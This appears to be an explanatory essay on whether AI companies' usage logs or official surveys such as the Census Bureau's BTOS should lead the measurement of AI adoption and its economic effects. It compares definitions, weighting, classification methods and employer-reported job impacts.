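# Should AI companies or official statistical agencies lead the measurement of AI's economic impact?

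## What counts as AI use, and why adoption figures differ

Measuring the economic impact of artificial intelligence means finding out how many firms and workers use AI, what they use it for, and how that use affects jobs, wages and output. AI companies and public statistical agencies hold most of the data. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft record how people use their products and choose what to publish from those records. Statistical agencies, mainly the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics in the United States, survey samples of firms and households and hold employment records. Economists at universities and central banks also run surveys. Who leads the measurement matters to anyone who has to act on the figures, such as a legislature deciding whether to fund retraining or a central bank assessing the labour market.

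Respectable surveys for the end of 2025 found that 18 percent of US firms used AI, 41 percent of US workers used it, and 78 percent of the workforce had an employer that used it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that adoption estimates from recent studies differ by more than a factor of ten. Much of this variation exists because surveys measure different things under the same name. Some of it has no agreed explanation yet, and the unexplained part matters when deciding whom to trust.

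### Exposure, adoption, purpose and effect

An exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist with, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Researchers often build these scores from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks. For example, they go through a payroll clerk's tasks, judge which ones a model could do or speed up, and combine the judgements into one number for the job. Adoption is the share of firms, or of workers, that report using AI in a stated period. Purpose is what those users use AI for. Economic effect is the difference between actual employment, pay or output and what it would have been without AI.

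People often infer one of these from another, usually effect from exposure. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) tested the first step, from exposure to use. They asked US workers for their occupation, showed them its ten most important tasks according to O*NET, and asked which tasks they perform and which of those they use generative AI for. Exposure scores accounted for between 5 and 53 percent of the variation in adoption across occupations, depending on the score used. Clerical and administrative jobs stood out, with high exposure but much lower use than the scores would suggest. The researchers suspect that the reasons are modest technical skills and privacy and compliance rules. Use also varied widely among people doing the same task, and no task had more than 70 percent of the workers who perform it using AI for it.

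Exposure to AI is a poor guide to its actual use. Finding out what people use AI for also requires separate evidence. Company usage logs contain plenty of this evidence, but they don't cover people who don't use the product. A high adoption rate also reveals little about AI's effects. In a Census Bureau supplement from the winter of 2025–26, only about 2 percent of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment.

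### What a statistical agency has that a company lacks

An AI company's logs cover only its own customers. The Census Bureau draws about 1.2 million businesses from a national register every year for its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), taking the same proportion from each combination of state and sector. It splits the sample into six panels of about 200,000 and sends the questionnaire to one panel every two weeks, so each business receives it once every twelve weeks. A bakery that has never used a chatbot would not appear in any AI company's chat logs, but it is as likely to be selected for the survey as the software firm next door.

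The Census Bureau also publishes its procedure. Its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) lists the industries the survey excludes, including farming and public administration, and explains how the Bureau reweights answers to make up for firms that do not reply and how it computes the margin of error. The law also bars the Bureau from releasing answers in a way that could identify a business, and the Bureau promises firms this protection in its *Information for Respondents to Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)*. That promise gives firms some reason to be candid about things they would not tell a supplier.

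These advantages are smaller in practice than in theory. Response is voluntary, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses answered during the winter supplement, a response rate of around 10 percent. The Bureau reweights the responses by state, sector and three bands of firm size, but this won't correct the bias if firms that like AI are more or less likely to respond than otherwise similar firms. Confidentiality is also under some pressure. A 2026 order from the Commerce Department, the Bureau's parent, forbids the Bureau to protect respondents by adding random noise to its data, and *Standard Deviations* (The Census Project, 2026) records complaints that the order bypassed the usual expert review. The ban may matter less for BTOS than for other Census products, because BTOS relies on rounding and on withholding figures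 that might identify a respondent.

### One invented economy, three correct answers

Suppose an economy has 100 firms, of which 90 have 10 workers each and 10 have 110 each. The small firms employ 900 workers and the large ones employ 1,100, for a total of 2,000. Fourteen of the small firms and four of the large ones use AI.

Of the 100 firms, 18 use AI, so the adoption rate is 18 percent when every firm counts equally. The employment-weighted rate counts each firm in proportion to its workers. The 14 small firms that use AI employ 140 workers and the 4 large ones employ 440, which makes 580 of the 2,000 workers, or 29 percent.

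A survey could also ask the workers. If half of the 580 use AI themselves, that gives 290 people. If a quarter of the other 1,420, whose employers do not count as users, use it unprompted, that adds 355. The worker rate is then 645 out of 2,000, or 32 percent.

Everyone in this economy has reported accurately, but more than half of the people who use AI work at firms that count as non-users. In the real figures, a worker rate above the employment-weighted rate would show that some people use AI at firms that answer no.

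### The Census series and its three wordings

The Bureau first put AI questions into BTOS in September 2023, asking whether the business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent at that time to about 10 percent by late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The Bureau chose the narrow phrase to capture significant use and leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails. Critics thought it left out most business use of AI. Ramp, a corporate-card company, compared the official rate with its own spending data in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, and found that 46.6 percent of businesses in that data used AI.

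From 17 November 2025 the Bureau asked instead about use "in any of its business functions", and the rate jumped to about 18 percent. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) calculates that adoption under the old question grew by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September, or roughly a third of a point a month. A federal shutdown kept the Bureau from collecting data for several weeks before the switch, but at that pace real growth during the gap would account for less than one point of the jump. The other seven or so come from the new wording. The industry figures are consistent with this, since the rate rose by 159 percent in manufacturing, from under 5 percent to about 12, but by 47 percent in professional services. A factory that uses AI in its marketing office but not in production could honestly answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

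Growth since then has been real, because the question stayed the same for eleven months. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a rate between 17 and 20 percent from December to May. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the Census releases by the consultancy Kent Applied, lists a rate of 24.6 percent for the two weeks ending 4 October 2026.

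The wording then changed again, for a reason unrelated to measurement. Willison (2026) noted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that since 19 October the questionnaire has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note in brackets that this was previously called AI. The Bureau attributes the change to an executive order. The next two readings in Kent Applied's table are 24.2 and 25.0 percent. Each comes from a different panel of businesses, so movements of half a point mean little (Allen averages four readings for this reason), and "about a quarter of US employer businesses" is as exact as the newest data allow. A clearer sign of trouble is the share of respondents who ticked "do not know", which was 10 to 11 percent at the end of 2025 and 13.9 percent by early December 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026).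 Nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise. Still, a president was able to change the wording of the country's main AI adoption survey from one fortnight to the next, which counts against the agencies leading the measurement. In their favour, the Bureau published the new questionnaire and the reason for the change, so outsiders could quote them.

### Setting the US figures side by side

People most often compare BTOS figures with those from two other surveys. Academic and Federal Reserve economists run the first, the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), which covers about 5,000 US adults aged 18 to 64 online every quarter. Respondents come from a commercial panel whose members take surveys for small payments, so they are not a random sample. The economists compensate by copying questions from the government's Current Population Survey and weighting the responses to match it. Their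 results are also close to the official ones on hours, earnings and working from home, which they did not set out to match. People who answer online surveys for money might still be unusually at ease with chatbots, but Bick and colleagues reply that the RPS figure for ChatGPT use agrees with one from a survey that drew random postal addresses and included people without internet access.

The RPS question is "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" In November 2025, 40.7 percent of employed adults said yes. In the newest wave, from the second quarter of 2026, the share was 45.2 percent, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED database entry for the series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026).

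The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta polls senior executives in its Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU). In November 2025, the bank asked them which of seven technologies their firms used, including robotics, autonomous vehicles, image processing and text generation by large language models (LLMs). It received 1,032 replies.

| Measure | Who answers | What counts | Period asked about | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
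| BTOS, by firm | Someone at the business | AI in any business function | Last two weeks | 18% (end of 2025), 25% (1 November 2026) |
| BTOS, employment-weighted | Someone at the business | AI in any business function | Last two weeks | 32% (November 2025 to January 2026) |
| RPS | The worker | Generative AI for the job | None named | 41% (November 2025), 45% (second quarter of 2026) |
| SBU, employment-weighted | A senior executive | Text generation by LLMs | Current use | 54% (November 2025) |
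| SBU, employment-weighted | A senior executive | Any of seven technologies | Current use | 78% (November 2025) |

The effect of weighting is the easiest difference to measure, because the Bureau can compute both rates from the same answers. Weighting firms by employment raises the 2025 rate from 18 to 32 percent. The effect was proportionally larger in 2018. *AI Adoption in America* (2023) reports that fewer than 6 percent of firms in the Bureau's business survey that year used any of five AI technologies, while the employment-weighted rate was just over 18 percent. An unlabeled figure of 18 percent could therefore be the employment-weighted rate for 2018 or the share of firms using AI in 2025.

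The test from the invented economy applies to the gap between the firm figure, 32 percent, and the worker figure, 41 percent. Even if every worker at the AI-using firms used AI, they would make up only 32 percent of the workforce. Taken at face value, the two surveys therefore imply that at least 9 percent of workers use AI at firms that did not say yes. The real share must be much higher. If half the workers at the AI-using firms use it, they account for 16 of the 41 points, and the other 25 must come from the remaining 68 percent of the workforce. More than a third of those workers would then be using AI at firms that answered no or "do not know".

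The Bureau has direct evidence that some of this happens. In its winter supplement it also asked whether workers used AI in their tasks, and 23 percent of firms said they did, compared with the 18 percent that reported AI in a business function. Weighted by employment, the 23 percent becomes 41 percent. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that some firms have worker use but no firm-level use, and that others have the reverse. The 41 percent matches the RPS figure only by coincidence. It counts everyone employed at such firms, including those who never use AI, so it should be well above the share of workers who do. Since it isn't, firms' respondents are missing a good deal of use, or RPS respondents count very light use, or the RPS panel over-represents AI users. Allen doubts that hidden use is still a major cause of the differences, because executives in the SBU report such high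 rates. That reasoning works for the SBU but is much weaker for BTOS, whose respondents report far less use.

The reference period matters less than one might expect, at least among workers. In the November 2025 RPS, 40.7 percent used generative AI for work, and 35.2 percent had done so in the previous week. A two-week window like the Census Bureau's would therefore lower the RPS rate by at most five or six points. Longer and looser periods have a bigger effect. WICPA's *Rising AI adoption spurs workforce changes, new survey finds* (2026) reports a 2026 finding by the polling firm Gallup that half of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 28 percent do so a few times a week and 13 percent daily. The treatment of "do not know" answers has a smaller effect still. The Bureau keeps them in the denominator, and dropping them would have raised the late-2025 rate from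 18 to about 20 percent. Scope should make the BTOS rate higher, since BTOS covers all AI and the RPS only generative AI, but the RPS rate is higher.

Industry mix does not explain much of the gap between the RPS and the BTOS either. Within finance, the RPS rate was 63 percent and the BTOS rate about 30; in wholesale trade, they were 48 and 13. The industry rankings in the two surveys are quite similar, but the adoption rates differ in nearly every industry.

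Allen attributes much of the gap between the BTOS's 18 percent and the 78 percent from the SBU's survey of executives to sampling and weighting. He points out that firms with fewer than 50 employees make up about 90 percent of BTOS responses and 38 percent of the SBU's. That was a reasonable guess when he wrote in April 2026, but the Census Bureau now has an employment-weighted rate of 32 percent, which is the right figure to compare with the SBU's 78. Weighting therefore explains 14 of the 60 points and leaves 46. The breadth of the SBU's list explains some more. Counting only text generation lowers the SBU figure to 54 percent, which is still 22 points above the Census figure, even though the Census question covers every kind of AI.

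Several things could explain that gap. A list of named technologies prompts respondents to remember AI use better than a single yes-or-no question does. Executives may know about projects that the person filling in a Census form does not. They may also feel some pressure to say that their firm is keeping up, a bias Allen mentions but nobody has measured. After two years of a question about producing goods and services, BTOS respondents may still assume the Bureau means serious use. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that asks the same firms both questions. Until then, the SBU is best read as Allen suggests, as an upper bound on how many people work where AI is available, with BTOS as the figure for businesses and the RPS as the figure for workers.

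Spending data also measure adoption, but they have different gaps. By September 2026, more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which uses Ramp's records. Payment records are less prone to errors of memory than people's reports of their own AI use. But these records cover only Ramp's customers, miss people who use free accounts, and count unused subscriptions.

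### The same problem across borders

International comparisons combine these differences. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) reports that 19.95 percent of EU enterprises used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year before, according to Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. The survey covers only enterprises with ten or more employees and counts those that use at least one AI technology. BTOS has no minimum size, but leaving out the smallest firms would probably raise the US rate of 18 percent by no more than a point or two. In Willison's chart of the October 2026 data, every size class below 50 employees has a rate between 21 and 24 percent. Larger firms have clearly higher rates, reaching 41 percent among those with 250 or more employees, but there are too few of them to raise the overall rate much.

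The Canadian survey differs from the US one in two ways that can cancel out. Its question is about using AI to produce goods or deliver services, much like the wording the Census Bureau gave up, and it covers twelve months rather than two weeks. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) gives a rate of 19.2 percent for the second quarter of 2026, close to the US rate of about 20 percent at the time. The year before, when both countries used the narrow wording, the rate was 12.2 percent in Canada and about 9 percent in the US. The longer period probably accounts for part of that gap. Like BTOS, the Canadian survey includes employers with fewer than ten staff. It may not continue, since *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* (Friesen, 2026) calls the latest release the agency's "final business survey".

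The UK's Office for National Statistics asks businesses, including very small ones, whether they currently use any AI technology on a list. About 23 percent said they did in late September 2025, up from about 9 percent two years earlier. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade runs a separate survey, *AI adoption survey 2026* (2026), which also covers how often firms use AI and what share of their staff use it.

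The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, offers the closest thing to a common standard. Its definition of an AI system, which members adopted in 2019 and revised in 2023, covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Some national statistical offices already use similar definitions. The Irish CSO's *Artificial Intelligence* release describes systems that use data to predict, recommend or decide "with varying levels of autonomy", and reports that 20.2 percent of enterprises used them in 2025. The OECD's comparative tables on business technology cover firms with ten or more people, as Eurostat's do. Even with a shared definition of AI, each country would still choose its reference period and decide which uses inside a firm count. The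 American rate nearly doubled in November 2025 solely because the Census Bureau changed which uses it counted, while its examples of AI stayed the same.

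## How AI companies turn usage logs into economic data

Surveys can count the people who use AI, but few respondents could list everything they asked a chatbot to do last month. AI companies' usage logs record those requests. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have each published research that turns logs into figures about work. All four use a language model to match conversations to tasks or activities in O*NET, and many of the doubts about their figures come from that matching.

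### One conversation in the Anthropic Economic Index

Since early 2025 Anthropic has published the Economic Index, a series of reports and datasets on how people use its chatbot, Claude. If a biologist pastes a broken script into Claude and asks for a repair, her conversation can enter the index only if Anthropic samples it. Claude reads each sampled conversation and answers a set of questions written by Anthropic's researchers, such as whether the conversation is for work, coursework or personal purposes. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues designed the tool for this analysis, formerly called Clio and now Anthropic Insights, so that no human has to read the raw conversations.

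Claude also matches the conversation to a task in a three-level hierarchy. Anthropic's researchers built the hierarchy from O*NET's tasks, according to *Where can AI be used?* (2026). The biologist's request would probably be classified as modifying software to correct errors, the most common task in the index. The tool adds up the answers, and the researchers see only the categories and the percentage of conversations in each. Anthropic then publishes the totals. Because O*NET links tasks to occupations, anyone can convert the task shares into occupation shares. That conversion counts the biologist's conversation as a programmer's work because it doesn't use her actual job.

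In an account of its work with outside researchers, Anthropic (2026) concedes that a badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because the privacy protection keeps anyone from reading the text. Its own staff deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks.

The January 2026 report covered about a million conversations on Claude.ai and a million records from the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. In it, Anthropic (2026) introduced five measures it calls "primitives": the skills of the user and the AI, the complexity of the task, how much autonomy Claude had, whether it succeeded, and whether the purpose was work, education or personal. Claude estimates all five from the transcript, including whether it succeeded. The ten most common tasks made up 24 percent of Claude.ai conversations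 and 32 percent of API records.

The index also separates automation, where the user hands over a task with little further input, from augmentation, where the user learns, iterates or asks for feedback. Automation had overtaken augmentation on Claude.ai in August 2025, but by November augmentation was ahead again, at 52 percent to 45 percent. Anthropic suspects that new features such as file creation and memory contributed to the reversal. A series based on logs can jump when the company changes its product, even if the economy hasn't changed, much as the Census Bureau's series jumped when the Bureau reworded a question.

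For the June 2026 report, Anthropic replaced its seven-day samples with continuous sampling, which lets it track use by the hour. Tax conversations on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Personal use rose from about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends. No official survey of AI use has a time resolution nearly as fine. The patterns also fit what people are known to do at those times, which is some evidence that the classification works.

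Anthropic also began to label what each conversation produces, and published separate monthly data for the API and for chat together with Cowork, its product for longer office tasks. Explanations were the most common output, at 17 percent, followed by documents and reports at 15 percent. A count of conversations gives equal weight to outputs that require very different amounts of computation. Among work conversations, building an app typically takes more than three times as much text processing as the median conversation and some fifteen times as much as an explanation. The median blog post takes 13 rounds of exchange in chat or Cowork but a single human prompt in Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

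The June report also added a survey of users, with answers linked to the logs of about 9,700 people. This makes it possible to compare what people do with Claude to what they expect for their jobs, which neither logs nor an ordinary survey would allow alone. But about 30 percent of the respondents work in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 percent of US workers, and only 12 percent are women. Their optimism about pay and job security therefore reflects the views of keen Claude users and can't be generalized to the workforce.

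### ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini

OpenAI (2026) defends publishing its own data on the grounds that AI adoption is accelerating faster than traditional economic measurement can track. The company released its first large study with *How people are using ChatGPT* in September 2025, drawing on more than a million conversations from consumer accounts. Harvard's D3 Institute describes how the researchers compared usage with employment and demographics by sending pre-approved queries to an outside vendor that held the data. The system returned results only for groups of 100 or more users, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Over the study period, messages unrelated to work rose from 53 to 73 percent of the total.

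OpenAI now publishes a regular dataset, *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which classifies a million consumer messages a month from July 2024 to September 2026. Its licence lets anyone reuse the data with attribution. In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, Rijo (2026) examined all 24 files and found that the share of messages about work fell from 51.6 to 32.2 percent, while the share seeking help with programming, maths and data analysis fell from 13.5 to 4.6 percent.

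Work's share of ChatGPT messages can fall while AI use at work grows. The RPS adoption rate for work rose over much the same period, and if ChatGPT's total traffic grew by more than about 60 percent, as it almost certainly did, the number of work messages rose too. Some work has probably also moved out of the sample, which excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Different releases may not be comparable either. Southern (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Data* that the new release shows a smaller rise in information-seeking than OpenAI's earlier data.

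Microsoft's main contribution is a set of scores for how exposed each occupation is to AI, based on real conversations. *Working with AI* (2025) classified 200,000 conversations with Bing Copilot, a public chatbot, both by what the user was trying to do and by what the AI did. When someone asks how to descale a coffee machine, for example, the user is maintaining equipment and the AI is giving instructions. People most often wanted help with gathering information and writing. To calculate the scores, Microsoft's researchers combined data on which occupations perform each activity with measures of how often and how successfully AI helped with it.

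Microsoft's AI diffusion reports come closer to measuring an adoption rate. They estimate the share of people in each country who use AI by adjusting data on Microsoft's own products to account for people who use other devices, so any error in the adjustment carries over to the estimate. In *No, everyone is not using AI for everything*, the blogger yegg (2026) considers the US figures consistent with a Gallup survey in which 19 percent of Generation Z said they never use AI.

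The largest study, *Google’s AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), analysed 14.65 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026. In the median occupation with any AI use, people used AI for 21 percent of the tasks. That figure depends partly on sample size, because Google discards any cluster of conversations with fewer than ten users, which removes rare tasks. Only 14 percent of conversational use was for work, less than half the share in ChatGPT's consumer data.

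Google's researchers find no evidence that AI is about to displace white-collar workers on a large scale. Attempts to automate a whole task made up less than 10 percent of conversations about non-routine cognitive work. But the study lacks the content of paid API requests and omits Google's office software and coding agent, and these are where one would expect the most automation. At Anthropic, 75 percent of API records counted as automation, compared with 45 percent of Claude.ai conversations, according to TechInformed, which also warns that the two companies define automation differently. Google's data therefore support a claim about chatbots and search but only weakly support one about white-collar work.

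| Dataset | Sample | What outsiders can download | What it leaves out, besides rival products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Index, January 2026, by Anthropic | About 1 million Claude.ai conversations and 1 million API records, November 2025 | Task shares, the five primitives, breakdowns by country and region | Claude bought through resellers, some business accounts |
| Signals v3.0, by Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI | 1 million consumer messages a month, July 2024 to September 2026 | 24 spreadsheets by topic, country, age and other traits | Business accounts, Codex, under-18s, users who opted out of training |
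| Microsoft's *Working with AI* | 200,000 Bing Copilot conversations | Results by activity and occupation | Copilot in Microsoft's workplace software |
| ATLAS v1.0, by Iscenko and colleagues at Google | 14.65 million interactions, 6 to 19 April 2026 | No task-level data | Content of paid API requests, Google Workspace, Translate and other products |

Some of the missing data on business use has begun to appear. OpenAI now has a separate set of enterprise data, and *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) combines workplace ChatGPT records with employees' job titles. The consumer and business data still come from different populations, and no public dataset combines and weights usage across all four companies' products to measure overall AI use.

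### Testing the logs against a survey

If the logs measured which work people do with AI, the companies' results should resemble one another and what workers report. Bick and colleagues compared the task shares from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft with those from the RPS across 332 O*NET activities. They left Google out because it has not released the necessary data.

The survey agreed poorly with the companies' data. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, its correlation was 0.34 with Anthropic's shares, 0.11 with OpenAI's and 0.10 with Microsoft's. Correlations between the companies' own shares were also weak, at 0.38 for OpenAI and Anthropic, 0.26 for OpenAI and Microsoft, and 0.08 for Anthropic and Microsoft. AI use was also far more concentrated in the logs, where the ten largest activities accounted for 46 to 61 percent of it, compared with 22 percent in the survey.

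These correlations overstate how general the disagreement is. When the researchers compared only the ranking of activities, the correlations rose to 0.62–0.69 between companies and 0.35–0.57 between the companies and the survey. The sources rank activities somewhat similarly but give very different sizes for the top few. A single activity accounts for at least half of the squared difference between the survey and each company.

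For OpenAI that activity is editing written materials or documents, which accounts for more than 15 percent of ChatGPT use, although only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists it. People in many other occupations also edit. Suppose a lawyer pastes a brief into ChatGPT and asks it to tighten the argument. In O*NET, this is part of preparing legal documents, because O*NET tasks combine an activity with its purpose in a job. The classifier has the text and the request but usually not the user's occupation, and "edit written materials" fits the request very well. In the RPS, the same lawyer would see a list of legal tasks and tick the one about preparing documents.

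Labelling the lawyer's request as editing is reasonable if the aim is to learn what AI does. But converting tasks to occupations credits the lawyer's use to editors and the few other occupations with an editing task. Anthropic's linked survey may show the same problem. Managers make up 23 percent of its respondents, but Anthropic's classifier assigns only 4 percent of sessions to management. Anthropic attributes this gap to managers using Claude for things other than managing. Bick and colleagues conclude that occupation shares derived from chats are probably an inaccurate proxy for exposure to AI, and they name several studies of AI and employment that use them this way.

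Better classification would not remove every difference, because a task's share of chats is not its adoption rate. Bick and colleagues write the number of chats about a task as ω × a × n, where ω is the task's share of all work, a is the share of workers doing the task who use AI for it, and n is the number of chats each use takes. If debugging makes up 5 percent of work, 60 percent of the workers who do it use AI for it, and each use takes ten chats, the product is 0.30. If scheduling makes up 30 percent of work, 20 percent use AI for it, and each use takes one chat, the product is 0.06. Debugging would then produce five times as many chats as scheduling, although AI would assist with twice as much scheduling as debugging.

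OpenAI has a partial remedy for the missing occupations. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) linked messages to their senders' occupations and set aside widely shared tasks, such as editing, as "generic". They found that 16.8 percent of work messages, and 43.5 percent of those specific to an occupation, concerned tasks that historically belong to an occupation other than the user's. These figures imply that only about 39 percent of work messages are specific to any occupation, so assigning an occupation to the rest would be mostly guesswork.

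This finding also exposes a gap in the survey. Because the RPS lists only ten tasks from a worker's own occupation, a lawyer who uses AI to write code cannot report it. Lawyers also cannot report editing as a separate task, which partly explains why editing makes up just 0.1 percent of AI use in the survey. The two methods were bound to disagree here, and the size of the disagreement does not show how much of the error is in the logs. The survey also records whether workers use AI for a task but not how much, and it misses AI features that respondents do not recognise as AI.

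Timing may add to the differences, because the comparison used Anthropic data released in March 2025 and survey answers collected from August 2025 to May 2026. Both methods also rely on O*NET, so they share its faults. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found 79 missing tasks in just six occupations.

Grouping the 332 activities into 37 broader ones raises the survey's correlation with both OpenAI's and Anthropic's logs to 0.54, but with Microsoft's to only 0.21. The logs are therefore more trustworthy for broad activities, such as writing or programming, than for narrow tasks. The survey is the better source for comparing occupations because each respondent's job is known.

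### Who can check the companies

The comparison with the RPS was possible because three companies had published task-level data, but it could not test how the companies chose their samples or what they removed beforehand. In Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says of company data, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which pooled 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets. About 5,000 people held these conversations with 52 models between 2023 and 2025 and consented to share them.

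When the Observatory's researchers applied Anthropic's filter to this collection, it dropped about 48 percent of the conversations. If the filter removed only small talk and role-play, the relative sizes of work tasks would stay the same, but readers could still mistake the published shares for shares of all use. A task with 10 percent of the remaining conversations would make up only about 5 percent of the original ones. It would be more serious if the filter removed some kinds of work more than others, and researchers cannot tell whether it does from the 48 percent figure alone. They also cannot tell how much of Claude's own traffic the filter removes, because the Observatory's volunteers differ from Anthropic's customers and used a different mix of models. Anthropic could answer both questions by publishing what the filter drops, by category.

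Larger collections of donated conversations now exist. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from a panel of Americans who agreed to share them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) uses the complete histories of 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Personal use made up between 55 and 64 percent of conversations in each country, which broadly supports OpenAI's finding that most consumer use is not for work. People who share their chat histories may not be typical users, but outsiders can reclassify these conversations, which they cannot do with a company's summary tables.

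In a pilot in spring 2026, Anthropic let groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each design a study of roughly 250,000 conversations. Anthropic kept the right to review results for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but the researchers were otherwise free to publish findings that embarrassed it. They never had access to the raw text, and they tested their questions on WildChat, a public set of conversations. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude data. The pilot excluded business and API customers, as Anthropic states in its appendix, so it provides little evidence about the use that matters most to employers.

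A company can also decide not to publish a finding. Wired reported in December 2025 that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left, and that people familiar with the matter blamed the company's growing reluctance to publish research on AI's economic harms. One of them, Tom Cunningham, had told colleagues that the team faced a conflict between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm. OpenAI replied that the team does rigorous work on disruption as well as benefits, and that the team's scope had grown since the company hired its first chief economist.

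Most of Wired's sources were anonymous, and the complaint concerned which research OpenAI would publish, not the accuracy of what it had published. Some later evidence favours OpenAI. It published Signals data showing a steep fall in the share of messages about work, even though this is unlikely to help it attract the business customers it wants. David Deming, one of the economists behind Signals, also co-wrote the paper by Bick and colleagues that found serious problems with matching chats to tasks. Neither fact answers the complaint, because outsiders still cannot know about a study that OpenAI started and then shelved.

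## What surveys, government statistics and payroll records show about jobs and output

Judging AI's effect on employment requires knowing how many jobs there would be without AI, which nobody can observe. Suppose a call centre with 100 agents adopts a chatbot and has 104 agents a year later. The chatbot reduced employment by six jobs if rising demand would otherwise have taken the centre to 110 agents, but added four if the centre would have stayed at 100. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases using usage logs or headcounts. They have to estimate employment without AI, either by asking managers or by using workers or industries that AI has affected less as a comparison.

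### Asking employers

From 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026, the Census Bureau added a supplement to BTOS that asked managers how AI had affected their business's total employment in the last six months. Tabarrok reports that 2.3 percent said AI had increased employment, 2.0 percent said it had decreased employment and 95.7 percent saw no change. Weighting firms by employment gives nearly the same result.

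The answers were much the same two years earlier, when *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) found that 2.8 percent of firms using AI reported an increase, 2.6 percent a decrease and 94.6 percent no change. Tabarrok takes the new percentages to cover only AI users too. On that reading, about 0.4 percent of all US firms had cut jobs because of AI by the winter of 2025–26, compared with a little over 0.1 percent in the earlier supplement. Some of that growth comes from the Bureau's broader definition of AI use, which brought in lighter users. Including them also lowers the share of AI users reporting a decrease, which was 2.0 percent. If all the firms that cut jobs were among the 10 percent that met the old definition, 3.6 percent of that group cut jobs.

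Most firms that use AI use it in limited ways, which may be why so few notice an effect. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing (52 percent), strategy and business development (45 percent) and IT (41 percent). Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85 percent reported that they used it for writing or editing, about half for searching for information, and only 13 percent for coding, although fixing software is the most common task in Anthropic's logs. Sixty-four percent of firms using AI changed nothing about the business in order to use it.

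According to Tabarrok, AI had taken over a task that an employee used to do at 10 percent of AI-using firms, supplemented existing work at 44 percent, and done something nobody had done before at 11 percent. Bonney and colleagues say that 66 percent of users rely on AI solely to augment tasks, which is consistent with the 44 percent only if they exclude the roughly half of users that reported no effect on tasks. In the earlier supplement, 26.6 percent of users said AI had replaced worker tasks. The fall to 10 percent probably reflects the arrival of lighter users more than firms returning tasks to employees. Among firms where AI did replace tasks, the share reporting that it replaced a moderate or large number rose from about 15 to 29 percent.

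Firms that used AI in more functions, or invested more in adapting their operations to it, were more likely to report a decrease in employment. The number of tasks for which workers used AI made no significant difference once Bonney and colleagues accounted for those two factors. Firms that used AI more broadly also performed better commercially, so weak sales don't easily explain the decreases. The 2 percent could rise as firms use AI for more than drafting emails, but a correlation in one survey is weak evidence for a forecast.

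Executives gave a similar account when Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia about the previous three years. More than 90 percent said AI had not affected employment, and 89 percent said it had not affected productivity, measured as sales per employee. To calculate averages, the researchers counted a small effect as 2.5 percent and anything above 5 percent as 7.5 percent. By this method, AI had lowered employment at US firms by an average of 0.09 percent. A firm that had cut a third of its staff would count the same as one that had cut 6 percent, so the average could understate the effect of a few very large cuts.

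The same executives expect much larger effects over the next three years, with those in the US predicting that AI will cut employment by 1.2 percent and raise productivity by 2.3 percent. US employees who were asked the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 US financial executives and found that larger companies expect AI to reduce their employment, while smaller ones expect modest gains. The executives in Yotzov's panels have forecast their own sales and employment well a year ahead, so their predictions deserve some weight, but they have very little practice at forecasting the effects of AI. In early 2024, 6.1 percent of the Census respondents expected AI to reduce their employment within six months, but two years later the share reporting a reduction was still only 2 percent.

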